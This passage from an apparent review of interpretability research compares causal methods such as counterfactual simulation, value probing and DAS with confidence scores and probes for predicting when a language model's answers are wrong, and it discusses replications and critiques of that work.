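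A more detailed map of IOI, made by training probes at many layers and tokens, shows a similar pattern. Many probes predicted correctness on familiar sentences, but very few still did so with Chinese names. Those few were at places where interventions also changed the model's output.

### A shift of increasing strength

One RAVEL experiment shows how the comparison changes as the task gets harder. The prompt gives two example cities from one country, then asks about a city in another. Huang and colleagues varied the country used for the examples, creating a series of prompts on which the model's accuracy fell from 89% to 72%, compared with 90% on the standard prompt.

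| Country of the examples | Accuracy (%) | Confidence, T = 1 | Confidence, T = 2 | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 89 | 0.903 | 0.933 | 0.932 |
| China | 88 | 0.860 | 0.902 | 0.916 |
| Italy | 87 | 0.893 | 0.911 | 0.929 |
| India | 85 | 0.876 | 0.911 | 0.928 |
| Zimbabwe | 82 | 0.866 | 0.898 | 0.947 |
| Panama | 78 | 0.789 | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Suriname | 72 | 0.693 | 0.739 | 0.931 |

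Counterfactual simulation scored near 0.93 throughout. First-token confidence also scored fairly well up to and including Zimbabwe, then dropped sharply for Panama and Suriname. With Vietnamese examples and a temperature of 2, it matched counterfactual simulation using a fraction of the compute. The causal method was therefore most useful when the model made more errors, which is also when a warning matters most. Every test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a higher share of errors does not explain the drop in first-token confidence's scores.

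A possible explanation is that the model sometimes repeats the country from its examples. It could do this with high confidence, which would mislead a confidence score. Suppose the question is about Lima and the model answers "Suriname". If the state at the word "Lima" still carries "Peru", inserting that state into verified examples will make the model output "Peru". Counterfactual simulation then gives "Suriname" a low score because the two answers disagree.

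Huang and colleagues also include the Suriname results among the ten main shifts. They list the accuracy there as 78%, but that is the figure for Panama, and accuracy for Suriname was 72%. The scores they list for confidence and counterfactual simulation are those for Suriname.

### Does a better causal variable predict better?

If causal role explains these results, directions that carry the variable more faithfully should also predict correctness better. The correlation between IIA and AUC-ROC broadly supports this, despite an exception in early layers. But Huang and colleagues plotted this correlation for familiar inputs, so it does not show that a higher IIA gives better predictions on unfamiliar ones.

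They therefore suggest that when two representations of a variable have a similar IIA, researchers could prefer the one with the higher AUC-ROC. This is sensible for prediction, but it makes the causal claim harder to test. They had already used AUC-ROC to choose which layers to intervene on, so they selected their causal variables partly for their predictive power.

The size of the variable also affects how strongly the results support a causal explanation. PriceTag needed a single direction, while RAVEL's country variable took up 1,024 directions, a quarter of the 4,096 dimensions that Llama-3-8B has for each token at a given layer. Replacing that much of the state may carry over much more than the country. The intervention can still predict well, but its success is weaker evidence that the country information alone explains the predictions.

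### Weaknesses in the design

All the results on altered prompts come from one model. Huang and colleagues tested three others, but only on familiar RAVEL prompts. In Llama-2-13B-chat, counterfactual simulation scored 0.877 and the best confidence score 0.649, but in the base version of Llama-3-8B the gap was small, 0.892 against 0.867. At a temperature of 2, first-token confidence rose from 0.836 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 0.898 in the 70-billion-parameter version, which casts some doubt on their conclusion that confidence scores do not become much more informative as models grow. The 13B model belongs to an older generation, so its low scores are little evidence about the effect of size.

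The averages also depend on the choice of shifts. All ten lowered accuracy, by between 1 and 27 points. Ten shifts on five tasks are a small sample of the ways prompts can vary, and another ten might have produced a different average. The error margins are standard deviations over the three random samples, so they reflect which questions were sampled but not the choice of tasks, shifts or model.

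Before scoring, the researchers also removed outputs they considered invalid, less than 10% of the total for each prompt. On IOI, these included replies such as "dog" in place of a name. On PriceTag, they included replies that contradicted themselves or reasoned at length without reaching a verdict. A deployed model will also produce such replies, perhaps more often on unfamiliar inputs, and output mapping can't score them properly because they contain no answer to extract.

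The comparison leaves out two obvious alternatives. One is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how often its answers agree. Ten such samples would take about as much computation as counterfactual simulation with ten verified examples, and would require no causal model, search for directions or labelled data. The other is to ask the model how confident it is. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work on stated confidence but did not test it. Either method could be worse than counterfactual simulation, particularly if the model repeats the same mistake every time, but without these tests it is hard to say whether the causal method is worth the extra work.

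Other researchers could add these baselines, since the prompts and labels are public. *OOD-Prediction*, a dataset page from the Stanford lab AIMS, lists 142,805 prompts from the five tasks. The prompts cover two models and both familiar and altered inputs, and each is labelled by whether the model answered it correctly.

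## Does a causal role make a feature a better predictor?

Causal features may predict correctness well, may predict it better than other features when inputs change, and may do so because they are causal, but these are separate claims. Counterfactual simulation's lead on altered prompts is evidence that causal features can predict better, at least in one model, but it doesn't show why. DAS might find directions that are stable for some other reason, in which case a method that found the same directions without interventions would predict just as well.

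### Models that judge their own code

In November 2026, Campos and colleagues published the closest study so far to an independent replication. They had two open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write programs and then judge each one with a single word, "Yes" or "No". A verdict counts as right if it agrees with the benchmark's tests. Averaged over passing and failing programs, the models' accuracy was only between 57% and 74%, so it would be useful to know which verdicts to trust.

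The causal variable V is the model's internal verdict, which the researchers located in six directions at the last token of the prompt. They fitted predictors on programs in one language and tested them on programs in another, using different competition problems for training and testing. The languages were Python, C++ and Java. They also transferred predictors between LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competition problems, and BigCodeBench, a benchmark of practical tasks that call software libraries.

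These are the AUC-ROC scores for verdicts, averaged over the languages:

| Method | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Correctness probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| Value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

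The Qwen3-Coder results look much like the Stanford ones. The ordinary probe matched the causal methods in the language it was trained on but did worse than them when the language changed. Value probing beat the best non-causal predictor for each pair of languages by 0.042 on average, with a 95% interval of 0.021 to 0.063. Counterfactual simulation had the same average lead, but its interval just reached zero.

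On gpt-oss, neither causal method significantly outperformed the ordinary probe, and value probing scored below it. This may be because gpt-oss is a reasoning model, and the researchers made it answer without reasoning. On a sample of 498 programs, letting it reason raised its accuracy as a judge from 62.4% to 67.8%.

No method transferred reliably between benchmarks. For Qwen3-Coder, every predictor trained on LiveCodeBench and tested on BigCodeBench scored between 0.453 and 0.485, worse than guessing. In the other direction, the causal methods scored 0.680 and 0.695 and the ordinary probe only 0.516, but plain confidence scored 0.669 without any training.

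Value probing did much better here than in the Stanford experiments, where it trailed counterfactual simulation badly. This is probably because V and the model's answer are nearly the same in this task. V has two values, and the model outputs one of them as the next token, which leaves little room for a later error that only counterfactual simulation could catch.

Campos and colleagues also tested whether the same methods could predict if the program itself was correct, regardless of the verdict. Here the causal methods lost their advantage. For Qwen3-Coder in a new language, they scored 0.810 and 0.806, against 0.799 for a simpler method that looks for the main direction separating passing from failing programs. We would expect this if V represents the model's opinion of the program, since that opinion is often wrong.

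The Stanford comparison did not test agreement between repeated answers. The study partly fills this gap with EigenScore, which measures how widely the model's internal states spread over several attempts at one problem. EigenScore scored only 0.528 at predicting whether Qwen3-Coder would solve competition problems in the three languages. After a change of language, confidence scored 0.775 and value probing 0.838.

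### Hard problems and wrong verdicts

The headline scores pool programs written for many different problems, which can overstate how well a predictor separates a model's right verdicts from its wrong ones. Suppose a model judges nine of ten programs correctly for one problem and two of ten for another, and a predictor gives every program for the easy problem a score of 0.9 and every program for the hard one 0.2. Right and wrong verdicts on the same problem then get the same score. The pooled AUC-ROC is still about 0.85, counting ties as half, because most of the right verdicts are on the easy problem and most of the wrong ones are on the hard problem.

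To separate the two abilities, Campos and colleagues also compared right and wrong verdicts only within the same problem. After a change of language, the ordinary probe and both causal methods scored between 0.616 and 0.618 on Qwen3-Coder. The causal methods' earlier lead must therefore have come mainly from recognising problems on which the model is an unreliable judge. On gpt-oss, the ordinary probe did best, with 0.652.

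The same thing happened with program correctness. A probe trained on Qwen3-Coder's state at the end of the problem description, before the model had written any code, scored 0.891 in the training language, compared with 0.886 for a probe trained on its state after the model had processed the finished program. Predictors like these can help decide which problems need proper testing, but they are of little use for picking the best of ten programs.

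### What the learned directions contribute

Campos and colleagues tested whether six directions transfer better than a whole hidden state only because a small classifier has fewer accidental patterns to learn. They ran value probing on random sets of six directions at the same layer. On Qwen3-Coder, the learned directions scored 0.70 to 0.75 in a new language and the random ones scored 0.48 to 0.61, so small size does not explain the gain.

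On gpt-oss, the learned directions scored 0.52 to 0.58 at layers 17 to 21, no better than random ones, even though IIA there was between 0.91 and 0.95. They did better at layers 11 and 13, where IIA was only 0.54 to 0.64. Huang and colleagues had found that higher IIA generally went with better prediction, but on gpt-oss the relationship was closer to the reverse.

As in the price example, the intervention may be too weak a test here because the inserted verdict is also the source program's own answer. The directions can therefore achieve a high IIA just by controlling which word the model outputs. In the later layers of gpt-oss, the state may already amount to a firm "Yes" or "No" that looks the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

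Random directions are also a weak baseline. Comparing against them rules out size as the explanation, but most random directions carry little information about the verdict. A good test of whether causality matters would include six directions chosen for how clearly they encode the verdict, without using interventions. None of the six predictors in the study uses directions chosen this way.

*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) suggests what such a comparison might show. In a toy transformer and in Llama-2-7B, ordinary least-squares probes tended to find directions along which the activations barely vary. These probes could read the feature, sometimes even on new data, but changing the activations along their directions had no effect on the model. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, found high-variance directions that did affect the model and closely matched those found by DAS. The researchers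 used intervention results to choose the size of the penalty, so the method still relied on causal evidence. But if DAS directions also have high variance, that might explain their robustness, and a well-regularised probe could achieve much of it too.

### Prediction without a causal role

A feature can also predict a model's behaviour on new data without helping to cause that behaviour. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. One accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets, and the other also requires them to nest properly. Only the first rule accepts "())(()", which has three of each but closes a bracket that was never opened. All the models learned the training task almost perfectly, but they classified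 strings like this one differently from one another.

The researchers then looked at attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. In some models, a head's attention at the end of a string like those in training separated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. Models with at least one such head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the new strings.

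To test whether these patterns caused the behaviour, Li and colleagues forced every head to attend equally to all earlier tokens. Models with heads that consistently attended to the misplaced positions became worse at applying the nesting rule. Models with a more common type of head, whose target depended on whether the final token was itself misplaced, became better at applying it. This second attention pattern was a sign that a model had learned the nesting rule, even though the pattern interfered with applying it.

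The two studies predict different things, so this doesn't directly contradict the Stanford result. Li and colleagues predict which rule each of many models will follow, while Huang and colleagues predict which of a single model's answers are right. A head may be a by-product of the kind of training that leads to the nesting rule, in which case its presence can distinguish one model from another. But within a single model the head is present for every input, so its presence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. A developer monitoring one model also has no population of 270 models to compare it with.

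Another of their findings casts some doubt on the causal methods. Removing the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but substantially changed behaviour on the new strings. Across models, the two effects had a correlation of just 0.24. DAS finds its directions on familiar inputs, and those directions may not play the same role on unfamiliar ones.

Ying and colleagues found a similar gap between prediction and control in their work on truth. The general direction they obtained from joint training had an accuracy of at least 0.85 in every domain. They also extracted directions that worked in only one domain. They added each direction to the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and measured the change in the log-probability difference between correct answers and wrong ones of the same type, such as two people's names. The domain-specific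 directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07.

If generality came from causal importance, the general direction should have steered the model best. But these steering effects are small, equivalent to changing the odds of the correct answer by about 5% and 7%, and they altered the model's confidence without reliably changing its answers. The test questions were all factual, whereas the general direction also reflected sycophantic lying. It had also been fitted on all the domains it covered, so its accuracy shows breadth more than transfer to new domains.

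### Dormant pathways

Any argument from causality also assumes that the interventions locate something the model normally uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* challenges this assumption with the dormant pathways described earlier, in which a patch changes the output through an activation that normally has no effect. Value probing might then mostly read this activation, and there would be no more reason to call it causal than an ordinary probe.

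The researchers trained DAS to find the name-position variable at two places in layer 8 of GPT-2. One was inside the layer's MLP, a block of neurons that earlier work had found to contribute little to the IOI task. The other was the residual stream, the running state to which every layer adds its output. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, where anything over 100% means that the preference reversed on average:

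| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The entire state | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without the idle part, while the residual-stream direction kept nearly all of it. The researchers even found an effective direction in the MLP after replacing its weights with random numbers, which suggests that the direction came from linear algebra rather than training. They recommend running DAS on the residual stream, since everything computed at a token has to pass through it, and checking the results by other means. Both Huang et al. and Campos et al. intervened on the residual stream.

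Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defended DAS in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Three of them, Huang, Icard and Potts, later worked on the Stanford paper. Wu and colleagues point out that the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only about 4% of cases, which they would count as a failure to find the variable. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often share a task and that three with an effect this large would together reliably change the answer.

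The reply also argues that the test rejects good directions. Its example is a network that copies its input. An input x produces the hidden state (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The third unit carries the signal, so copying it from a run on 5 into a run on 1 correctly changes the output to 5. Removing the part of this unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), that the output ignores leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shorter vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the good direction seems to fail.

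That result depends on leaving the vector at the shorter length it has after the removal. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes patching along the line the vector defines, which means restoring its length to 1, and this makes the output 5 again. The misleading direction, an equal mix of the first two units, also gives 5 before and after the removal. The test therefore cannot distinguish the good direction from the misleading one in this small network, where the output depends on only one direction. Later parts of GPT-2 depend on hundreds of directions, and there the test gave clearly different results for the two locations.

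Wu and colleagues make a stronger criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall. The experiment trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on that same pair, so a direction could fit its own pair without applying to any other. They also note that if the patch only has to make the model return the source's answer, the matching high-level model is trivial.

Some doubt remains even when the intervention is on the residual stream. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) measured how far several kinds of intervention, including DAS, push activations from their values in ordinary runs. The patched states differed from natural states by more than natural states differ from one another, even when the interventions had the intended effect on behaviour. A patch can therefore succeed partly because of how the network responds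 to states it does not normally reach.

### Circuits and tools that read activations

Other researchers have tried to predict performance from circuits, the networks of components that jointly produce a behaviour. *Inside-Out* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied vision transformers, which process images. It used one circuit measure to choose the best model for new data and another to track how a deployed model copes as its data change. These measures correlated with actual performance better than existing proxies, by an average of 13.4% and 34.1% respectively. They need no labels for the new data, but they estimate performance on a whole dataset and do not identify individual errors. The abstract contrasts them with proxies based on outputs, such as confidence, so the gain may come from using any internal information rather than circuits in particular.

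*Circuit Condensation* (2026) does rank individual errors. It trains a model to concentrate a behaviour in few connections, then extracts a small circuit from it. That circuit ranked the original model's errors with a median AUC-ROC of 0.894, compared with 0.645 for an equally small circuit from the original model. But the test defines errors by the original model's own margin between the answer options, so that margin would score a perfect 1. The result therefore measures how well a small circuit approximates the full model, not how well it predicts errors nobody has labelled.

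In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic and its fellows programme tested whether reading a model's activations helps to predict its behaviour more generally. They collected odd behaviours from real conversations and measured which changes to the prompt removed them. In one case, Google's Gemma model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. That fell to 1 of 30 when they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

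They then showed Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some runs, Claude could also use one of three tools that describe a model's activations. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two target models. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. They checked one tool's output for explicit statements that one caused the other, and found them for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

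This experiment did not test causal localisation. The researchers excluded patching and steering because intervening on the model would come close to running the experiment that Claude had to predict. The result concerns tools that read activations without intervening. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on such readings should count only as suggestive evidence until an intervention confirms them.
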